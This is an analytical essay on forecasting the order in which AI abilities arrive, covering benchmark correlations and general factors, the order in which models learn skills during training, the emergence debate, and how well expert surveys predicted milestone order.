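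In a better but still small comparison, using five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. Zhu's figure of 79.4%, from a leaderboard captured in July 2026, suggests that no general collapse followed.

Krakauer also claims that models trade off some abilities against others. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of -0.24. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. Similarly, if you subtract a pupil's average mark from their marks in five subjects, any subject above the average must be balanced by others below it. When five tests have nearly equal weights, as these did, the remaining correlations will average about $-1/(5-1)$, or -0.25, even if there are no trade-offs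 between abilities. The average Krakauer found is therefore not evidence of trade-offs, though the pattern of correlations between individual pairs of tests might still be informative.

### How progress over time inflates the correlation

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can create a strong correlation between scores on different tests. Suppose four early models take two tests and score (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20) and (30, 30). A model's score on the first test doesn't help predict its score on the second, so the correlation is 0. A year later, four new models each score 50 points higher on both tests, with scores of (70, 70), (70, 80), (80, 70) and (80, 80). The correlation among the new models is also 0, but across all eight models it is about 0.96.

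Now pool all eight. The average on each test is 50, the variance of each test is 650 and the covariance between them is 625, so

$$r = \frac{625}{650} \approx 0.96.$$

By the formula for two tests, the first component now captures about 98% of the variance, compared with 50% within each group. But once we know when a model came out, its strength on one test doesn't help predict its strength on the other.

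Epoch AI warns that its own correlations between benchmarks tend to be high when the models tested span many years, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test.

Several researchers have tried to remove the effect. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each of the five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date cut this factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead. Across 19 kinds of reasoning task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

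Part of the general factor comes from pooling old and new models, but a substantial part remains after adjusting for a straight-line trend over time. That adjustment may be too crude. If progress sped up or slowed down, a straight line would not remove all of the shared trend, and what remained would still look like a general factor.

Forecasters sometimes need the pooled correlation rather than the adjusted one. In the invented example, both abilities improved by 50 points within a year, so a forecast that they would rise together would have been right. The pooled correlation of 0.96 reflects this joint rise. The correlation of 0 within each group measures whether models that are unusually good at one ability for their time also tend to be unusually good at the other. Neither figure shows why the abilities rose together.

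### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which abilities would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Companies can only improve a model by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. The threshold view is a version of this idea that also claims most of the improvement comes at about the same time. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and work that improves one does nothing for the others. Abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so companies work on all of them.

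Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Suppose a company's next model gains ten points in each of mathematics, coding and law. The gains could come from one improvement, as in the deep world, or from three teams running separate training programmes, as in the contingent world. The scores would be identical either way, and so would every correlation and eigenvalue calculated from them. Comparing only models released in the same month doesn't solve the problem, because a company with more money and computing power could pay for more work on every ability and so lead on every benchmark.

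The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but couldn't do anything else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of fairly uncurated text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep world.

Epoch AI found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on this component if they were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

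Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no company has trained its models to do, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. Scores should rise in the deep world, but stay roughly flat in the contingent world while everything else improves, because nobody has trained models on that task. But outsiders don't know what companies train on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

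Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a visual pattern, searching for tokens hidden in boxes, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the contingent world. Ten models are too few to settle this, and puzzles like these are common enough that some companies may have trained their models on them.

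A controlled experiment would give cleaner evidence. Researchers could take two copies of one model, train only one of them on a particular ability, and then test both on abilities that the training left out. The deep world is more plausible if the trained copy improves on all of those abilities, and if the same thing happens when the experiment is repeated with many different trained abilities. Because the two copies differ only in that training, changes elsewhere in the industry wouldn't affect the comparison.

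If tasks draw on a shared ability, a company can't do much to change which AI abilities come first, because the order follows from how much of that shared ability each task needs. Otherwise, the order depends on what companies choose to work on.

### Putting people on the same scale

A single scale fits worse when it includes people as well as language models. If every benchmark has a positive slope, a test-taker who beats another on one benchmark must have the higher capability and should beat the other on all of them. The exceptions are usually modest among language models but very large between people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No value of $C$ for the average person can reproduce both results.

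A 2026 extension of the Epoch index deals with this by giving each test-taker four scores instead of one. The scores correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. It scores models and several human groups, from average people to committees of experts, on the same scales. By late summer 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge. They had probably passed average people but not experts on abstract puzzles, and they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agent tasks.

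The extended index also gives a forecast of the order in which abilities will arrive. If recent trends continue, AI will pass committees of experts at agentic tasks in about mid-2027, and the best human performers at abstract puzzles about a year later. A single scale couldn't give this forecast, because AI would pass each human group at everything at the same time.

Four axes predict missing scores better than one, but AI doesn't necessarily have exactly four abilities. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of axes until the analysts added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Even then, four runs out of ten put the human groups in different places, which moved some forecast dates by years.

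In tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, people and models failed at the same task for different reasons. When searching boxes for hidden tokens, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had already opened, and they scored 98% when given a written record of their moves. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when it received a text description along with the picture, although the text added no new information. A forecaster who ranked these tasks by how hard people found them would have expected the models to struggle with memory, but they struggled to use information they already had.

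### The objection about units

Lewis writes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that even if a single scale puts models in the right order, the distances between them may mean nothing. Epoch AI states that its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that these distances come from an S-shaped curve that the formula assumes.

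With a slope of 1, the curve counts an improvement from 27% to 50% as one unit and an improvement from 50% to 88% as two. Another curve would give different values. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve, so we can't tell from the data which distances are right. Lewis compares the index to IQ, which has the same weakness. A rise in IQ from 85 to 100 counts as equal to a rise from 130 to 145 only because of how test designers chose to set the scale.

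The choice of curve can affect whether a single factor dominates. Kearns analyzed the same models and tasks using two different curves. When he assumed a straight-line relationship between ability and score, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. With an S-curve, no single factor dominated, and the two largest accounted for about 41% and 37%.

The objection about units matters little to a forecast of order alone. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another leaves the benchmarks in the same order, provided their curves don't cross as they did in the example of A and B. The objection is much more serious for claims about how fast AI is improving. It also matters when forecasters want to know whether two abilities will arrive close together, because they then need distances as well as order. A gap of five points on the index can't be converted into years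 without assuming how fast AI will move along that part of the scale.

Lewis's second objection does call the order into question. The mix of abilities that the index measures can change as people add benchmarks. Many of those added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which newer models are best at. These abilities may therefore now count for more in a score that once measured a broad mixture, so a model can rise on the "general" scale mainly by improving at coding. Lewis admits that the evidence for this shift is far from conclusive. If it is happening, a task that looks close on the scale could be close only for the kinds of ability that recent benchmarks test.

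### What a general factor implies about order

A general factor, however large, doesn't show which ability will come first. Suppose five models come out a year apart and score 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on a law test, and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a coding test. The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, and the first principal component captures all of the variance. But the first model reaches 50% in coding, while no model reaches 50% in law until the fifth, four years later. If we swapped the two sets of scores, law would come first, and the correlation and the first component would be the same.

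This happens because the analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average, which removes the information about which test is harder. A strong general factor is therefore no evidence that abilities will arrive at the same time, even if they share a common cause.

To get an order, a forecaster has to add the benchmarks' difficulties back, as the Epoch index does. Once a few models have scored between zero and full marks on a new benchmark, the forecaster can use the general factor to estimate where the benchmark sits on the scale and predict which others AI will master before it. The large first components in the table are a good reason to expect this to work tolerably well for similar tests.

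To test how much a single number leaves out, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Three factors predicted the hidden scores modestly better than one, though with some prediction methods one factor did better. Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to represent paid work, but they didn't form a separate factor. Models that did well on academic tests generally did well on these too.

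These studies do not support extending this finding to every kind of ability. Their benchmarks are mostly tasks that a language model can do at a computer and that have scorable answers. The models are nearly all general-purpose language models, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index even if it is very capable in its own field. The correlations would have been weaker if the samples had included chess programs and robot controllers. The general factor therefore shows that certain abilities go together in the systems that companies have chosen to build, but not whether someone could build a system that has one of those abilities without the rest.

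A forecaster who knows that a new model leads in mathematics and coding can reasonably expect it to do well on a new science exam too. But these statistics can't be used to predict whether AI will be able to plan a wedding before it can run a shop, because neither task is on the scale.

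## Whether models learn skills in a fixed order

Most benchmark studies compare finished models, so they can't show the order in which a model learned its skills. To see that order, researchers need copies of the model saved during training. They can test each copy on the same set of small tasks, record when the model first does each task well, and repeat this for other models. If the models learn the tasks in much the same order, there is an order to predict, even if it doesn't match people's intuitions about intelligence.

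Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, ran this test on open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested about 20 copies of each model, saved at different points within the first trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. At this stage, the models were only learning to predict the next token.

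Of the test's 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string of letters, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites, most of which chained simple tasks together. For example, to turn "run" into "RUNNING", a model has to add the ending and switch to capitals. Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at the first saved copy of the model whose accuracy passed a fixed level, 80% for their main results.

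The models first learned to copy text and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. They then learned to switch between capitals and small letters, then to produce plurals and "-ing" forms, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translating words. They learned multi-step arithmetic and the harder composite tasks last, if at all. Most people would probably have guessed roughly this order, with at least one exception. The models usually scored zero throughout training on composite tasks that involved spelling a word backwards, although a child who can spell "running" can also spell it backwards.

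### How closely the models agreed

Spearman's rho between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. If the ranks behave like those of two normally distributed variables, an average of 0.81 means that two models learn about four out of five pairs of tasks in the same order. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 even though their training data differed greatly. Amber learned mainly from ordinary language, and Crystal learned from a mixture with much more code.

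The paper reports 45 pairs of models but lists only nine models, which would make $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairs. Its correlation table includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which brings the number of pairs to 45. Without that model the average correlation is 0.82, so the slip doesn't affect the result.

More importantly, Liu and colleagues rank every task a model never learned as tied for last. The rankings of two models that fail at the same tasks therefore match on those tasks, although nobody has seen which of them would be learned first.

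Composites came no earlier than their parts, as expected, in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 the composite came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. The paper doesn't explain why there are 76 cases when the suite has 38 composites. The 54 are weaker evidence than they look, because ties count as fitting the expected order, and with 91 tasks and only about 20 saved copies there must be many ties.

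Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite would change during training without using any scores on that composite. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity over examples that it got right, which gave a list of numbers called a function vector. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. So they predicted the curve for a held-out composite $c$ as a weighted sum of the other tasks' curves,

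$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t),$$

where $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at time $t$, and the weights $w_j$ depend on how similar the vectors are. The average $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so it measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape, and a curve that is too high throughout can still score 1. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model.

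That is impressive, but it isn't a forecast in the usual sense. The vectors come only from correct answers, so the method can't predict when a model will learn to do something it has never done.

Agreement between models also depends on what counts as learning a task. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score on it, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. They suggest this relative threshold is misleading for weak models. A model whose best score is 10% would pass at 8%, when it can hardly do the task.

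I think that's right as far as it goes, but the drop also tells us what the fixed threshold measures.

Suppose accuracy on two tasks starts to rise at the same time, but quickly reaches 100% on one and slowly reaches 85% on the other. The fixed threshold puts the second task much later, while the relative threshold puts the two closer together. The models are therefore consistent in when tasks become doable, which is what a sequence forecast needs, but much less consistent in when most of the improvement on each task happens.

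### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why different models might learn skills in the same order. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, called *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact or a small skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A model either has a quantum or doesn't, and training adds quanta in order of how much each reduces the model's prediction error. If every quantum helps by the same amount whenever it is needed, the model learns the most frequently needed ones first.

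They also assume that a few quanta are needed very often and a great many rarely, so that the $k$-th most common one is needed with probability

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, the error it could still remove is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This is a smooth curve, even though the model learns each quantum all at once. The theory can explain why a model's overall error falls steadily while particular skills appear abruptly.

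Suppose the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is 100 divided by the share of examples that need it. One example in 100 needs skill A, and one in 1,000 needs skill B. A developer then multiplies the number of examples that need skill B by 20.

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples at first, out of 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Steps to learn | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Examples after the change, out of 1,019 | 10 | 20 |
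| Steps to learn | About 10,200 | About 5,100 |

The model learns A long before B at first, but the order reverses after the change, even though neither skill has become easier for a person. The extra examples have to be new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that, on this account, repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones held an odd number of ones. The networks learned the puzzles roughly from most to least common. The evidence from language models was weaker. Predictions of most words improved gradually as models got larger, which fits the theory only if predicting each word depends on many quanta.

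The times in the example are also too simple. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested the 91 tasks, trained a network on two puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. Some training methods adjust a model by steps of nearly fixed size, so the common skill determines the direction of each step until the model has learned it, and then the full steps go toward learning the rare skill. If B took twice as long as A, it would arrive at around step 20,000 instead of step 100,000. A forecaster who relied on frequency would correctly predict that B comes after A, but would expect B far too late.

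A model can also fail to learn a rare skill at all. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the text or less. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The researchers explain that a small model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever reduces its error most. Larger models began to learn the biographies when they made up a smaller share of the text.

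A small model's failures may be a poor guide to what a larger one will learn, but the order in which its skills improve can still be useful. In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave a 70-million-parameter model extra data on whichever skills were furthest below their targets. They recorded the sequence and used it to train 12-billion-parameter models. On exam questions from several subjects, all eight large models reached every target, with about 60% fewer rounds of training overall than when every subject got an equal share of the data. Most of that reduction disappeared when the researchers reversed the sequence.

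Frequency can't be the whole explanation if some skills depend on others. Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent, but say a hierarchy might make more sense. If skill B needs skill A, multiplying B's data by 20 won't bring B much ahead of A. Training on one subject can also help with another. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models trained on formal logic before ordinary text averaged 87.4% on 17 simple tasks, compared with 77.3% for models trained on text alone.

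### How much is luck

Two training runs with the same design and data can still differ, because each model starts from random settings. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. Different runs learned one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, at very different times, and some of the smallest models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

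The researchers also trained networks on an artificial puzzle with 16 parts, and different runs learned the parts in different orders. The parts were built alike and were equally common, so on the quanta account only luck could decide which came first. This result therefore doesn't rule out a shared order among skills that are less alike. A shared order should appear only among skills that differ enough in frequency or difficulty to outweigh luck, and forecasters can only guess the order of the rest.

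### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Even a stable order would be hard to use if abilities arrived without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

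*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that such jumps may come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^5$. As $q$ rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a jump on whole answers. When the researchers gave partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

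Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be too generous. A model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Some jumps also remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their overall prediction error falls below a certain value, whatever their size.

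*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) takes a third position, that a researcher who trains only one model of each size can see a sudden jump in a skill when the underlying chance of learning it has risen gradually. The team reset the last layer of a small language model to random values and retrained the model 80 times on a mixture that included some multiple-choice questions. With the right mixture, the runs split into a group that learned to answer in the required format and a group that scored close to zero. A larger model learned the format every time. In experiments with addition, the chance of success rose fairly smoothly with size once a model was big enough to learn the task at all.

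As of November 2026, the dispute is partly settled. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and inside models during training. Nobody yet knows in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

The scoring problem affects order as well as suddenness. Liu and colleagues required an exact match on all 91 tasks, so a task with a long answer could come later than one with a short answer even if the model was equally accurate on each letter. This may help explain their oddest result, that three composite tasks came before both of their parts. All three involved giving a first letter, and a single letter is easier to get exactly right than a whole translated word.

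### From small tasks to research, planning and robotics

These experiments are good evidence that models with similar designs, trained to predict similar text, learn small skills in a similar order, and they are enough to rule out pure chance. They support forecasts about larger abilities only where the reasons for that order also apply to those abilities.

Models may not learn skills in a fixed order during reinforcement learning. None of the 91-task results cover this later stage, in which progress depends partly on how easily answers can be checked, and developers can decide what to teach first. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes training a model in turn on following instructions, two skills in Arabic grammar, mathematics and code, and compares this with mixing all five skills throughout. The developers could equally well have started with code, and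 a forecaster who knew only how common each skill was in ordinary text could not have predicted which order they would choose.

The finding about composites seems to carry over best. An agent that can't reliably book a venue is unlikely to plan weddings reliably, so it's fairly safe to forecast that booking will come first. Research agents should likewise be able to run a standard experiment before they can manage a whole project. But more than a quarter of the small cases broke the rule, even though the researchers had designed the tasks and knew their parts. With real work, people may be wrong about what the parts are. The robotics specialist, for example, wrongly thought a robot needed a sense of force to insert a key.

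Forecasters also can't use this kind of reasoning to rank two tasks when neither is part of the other. For example, neither proving a theorem nor planning a wedding is a step in the other, so no one in 2020 could have used this reasoning to predict which AI would do first.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast future capabilities by estimating how often each skill would help predict the training text. This is difficult for planning because the text may leave out most of the work. There are many articles about weddings, but far fewer complete records of the emails, phone calls and changes that went into planning one. It is even harder for robotics, because tightening a pipe joint takes a feel for the wrench that hardly ever helps predict the next word. A forecaster would have to count examples in the robot's training data instead, and companies rarely publish enough detail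 for that.

Developers could run a better test because they have the saved copies. They could use longer tasks, such as finding a bug in a program, fixing it and checking the fix, and record when a model became reliable at each step and at the whole task during reinforcement learning. If the order matched between two companies' models about as closely as it did between the small models, one company's model would be useful for predicting what the other's will learn next.

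## How well published forecasts got the order right

Nobody can test a forecast about whole jobs or famous problems on saved copies of a model, but some published forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. Chess took forty years. Because Simon gave both achievements the same deadline, he didn't predict which would come first. His generation may not have seen a need to. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts, quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck report that the field's young researchers thought great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. People who believed that had little reason to expect chess and other abilities to arrive far apart.

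In 1960 Simon expected machines to be technically capable of any human work within twenty years, which was badly wrong. But he also forecast an order, with people keeping their largest advantage over machines in handling rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unstructured problem-solving, and serving people face to face. Scoring only his date would miss this order, which looks good in 2026.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

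For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The researchers answered in 2016, before language models were good at much. Scott Alexander checked the milestones in 2023 for *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk. The table shows nine of them.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 until a 50% chance | Alexander's scoring in 2023 |
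|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 3 | Not met |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | Not met |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | Met in 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | Not met |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | Met in 2023 |
| Write a bestseller | 33 | Not met |
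| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | Not met |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | Not met |

Alexander was impressed by the experts' dates, which by his count showed no overall bias, with six milestones arriving earlier than expected and six later. But the early and late milestones were different kinds of task. The early ones included writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, while the late ones included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds and StarCraft. Early and late errors cancel out in an average date, but they make a predicted order less accurate because they push milestones past each other.

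The research organisation Rethink Priorities had scored the same survey in February 2023 and noticed the same pattern. It used the Brier score, which is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the milestone was met and 0 if it wasn't. The experts scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer.

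Rethink Priorities also ran a check that was closer to a test of order. It shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, which keeps the dates but removes any information about which milestone comes first. The score worsened to 0.31, which Rethink Priorities considered slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest.

I'm not convinced by this, for two reasons. It was a single shuffle, and another might have scored quite differently. And a shuffled forecast is a weak opponent, because it is still confident about particular milestones, only the wrong ones. A fairer opponent would have no opinion about order at all. By Rethink Priorities' estimate, the experts expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, or 28%, and 10 had happened. Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored

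$$\frac{10 \times 0.72^2 + 22 \times 0.28^2}{32} \approx 0.22,$$

which is almost as good as the experts' 0.21. (Rethink Priorities rounded the experts' probabilities down, which probably cost them a little.)

Scoring by pairs tests order more directly. This method pairs each milestone that had been met with each one that hadn't. A pair is right if the experts expected the met milestone sooner, and wrong if they expected it later. Ten met milestones and 22 unmet ones make 220 pairs. Based on the median dates that Rethink Priorities lists, the experts got 105 pairs right and 57 wrong, and gave both milestones the same date in the other 58. Excluding those ties, they were right in 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

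That figure depends heavily on four milestones that the experts had put at least twenty years away: decoding a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, proving publishable theorems and the Putnam contest. None had arrived by 2023, so these four accounted for 40 of the 105 correctly ordered pairs. Without them, the experts had 65 pairs right and 57 wrong, barely better than chance.

The experts may deserve a higher score, because they were predicting when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Six of the unmet milestones were games, such as Angry Birds, and laboratories may have lost interest in them. If we drop those six games and put the four distant milestones back, the experts had 88 pairs right and 30 wrong, or 75%.

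The experts put mathematics last, and that part of their forecast has held up poorly. AI systems that solve Millennium Prize problems can presumably match a good undergraduate at the Putnam. The theorem milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and people posed the most famous ones that AI has proved, so a strict judge could say the milestone is unmet. If we count it as met, it forms a wrongly ordered pair with every milestone that is still unmet, because it was last on the list. For example, the experts expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee about 38 years before AI could do publishable mathematics, and no robot is known to fold that fast yet.

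The survey's best-known forecasts have proved more accurate. The researchers correctly expected AI to translate languages and write school essays before it could work in a shop or as a surgeon.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, and this time the experts predicted the order much less accurately. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI reached the milestones. By his count, AI had reached nine, all earlier than the experts predicted. It had reached some before the survey began, and ChatGPT reached five more within about three months of the survey's end, though the experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They had again expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still had not done so.

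Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. Alexander suspects that the experts were reacting to how hard each task sounded rather than really forecasting dates. Whatever the year, he suggests, people say "about three years" for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for a medium one and about fifty for a hard one. Those intervals happened to fit in 2016 but not in 2022.

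If he is right, these surveys mostly rank tasks by how hard they sound to a person. That would make the surveys a fairly direct test of intuitions about intelligence, and would explain why even AI researchers put research mathematics at the end.

Between 2016 and 2022, forecasters moved the date for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027 and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, by Alexander's figures, but they still expected mathematics to come late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about 39 tasks. The researchers expected AI to take longest to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They expected this to take 27 years, and physically wiring a new house to take 17. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey, and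 no robot is known to have wired a house.

### Every task before every job

The strangest result in these surveys is also about order. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*.

| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
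| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

On the natural reading, this order is impossible. An occupation consists of tasks. Let $T_i$ be the date when machines can do task $i$, and let $S_j$ be the set of tasks in occupation $j$. Then machines can do the whole occupation at the latest of the dates in $S_j$, so

$$\max_j \max_{i \in S_j} T_i \;\le\; \max_i T_i.$$

The last occupation can't fall later than the last task. Yet experts put it between 69 and 104 years later.

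Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents answered the questions about tasks and occupations differently. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or they may have estimated when employers would replace people, although the question told them not to. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

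I find this last difference the most suggestive. In 2016, median estimates for automating AI research alone ranged from 80 years among respondents educated in Europe to 124 years among those educated in North America, while the combined forecast for every task was 45 years. So the contradiction appears as soon as people consider one demanding job, before they consider the full set of jobs.

The 2023 forecasts for tasks were inconsistent in a similar way. The researchers expected AI to do every task by 2047, but not to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until 2050. Different people answered each question, and those asked about "every task" may not have thought of Millennium problems. Still, respondents don't seem to have made their forecasts for "every task" by estimating when AI would do the hardest one.

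Both are *bundle questions*, which resolve only when AI has shown every one of several abilities. A plausible explanation is that "every task" makes people picture a single event, the arrival of a generally intelligent machine, while a list of jobs makes them picture separate obstacles. The surveys can't confirm this, because nobody asked the respondents what they were picturing. But if a change of wording can move the answer by 70 years, the forecasts for full generality can't be based on a settled view of how the abilities fit together.

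The wording of a question can also change the forecast order of individual milestones. Researchers can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, or for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. The second wording usually produces later dates, but it doesn't shift every milestone equally, so the order can change. Rethink Priorities compared ten of the 2016 milestones and found that the second wording gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

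### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for argument about what happened. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions from 421 people through the website AI Digest between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results.

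| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

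RE-Bench scores aren't percentages, so only the other four benchmarks can be ranked. The median forecast had SWE-bench highest, then Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Cybench actually finished above SWE-bench, but the other five of the six pairs were in the right order, so Kendall's tau is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

The forecasters put only one pair, Cybench and SWE-bench, in the wrong order, and a single task made the difference. According to Cotra's notes on the survey, Claude Opus 4.5 got the top Cybench score by solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. If it had solved 31, it would have scored 79.5%, below the SWE-bench score, and the forecasters would have had the whole order right.

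However, the starting scores were already in the order that the forecasters predicted. A forecast of no change in 2025 would have missed the actual scores by up to 48 percentage points but still put the same five pairs in the right order.

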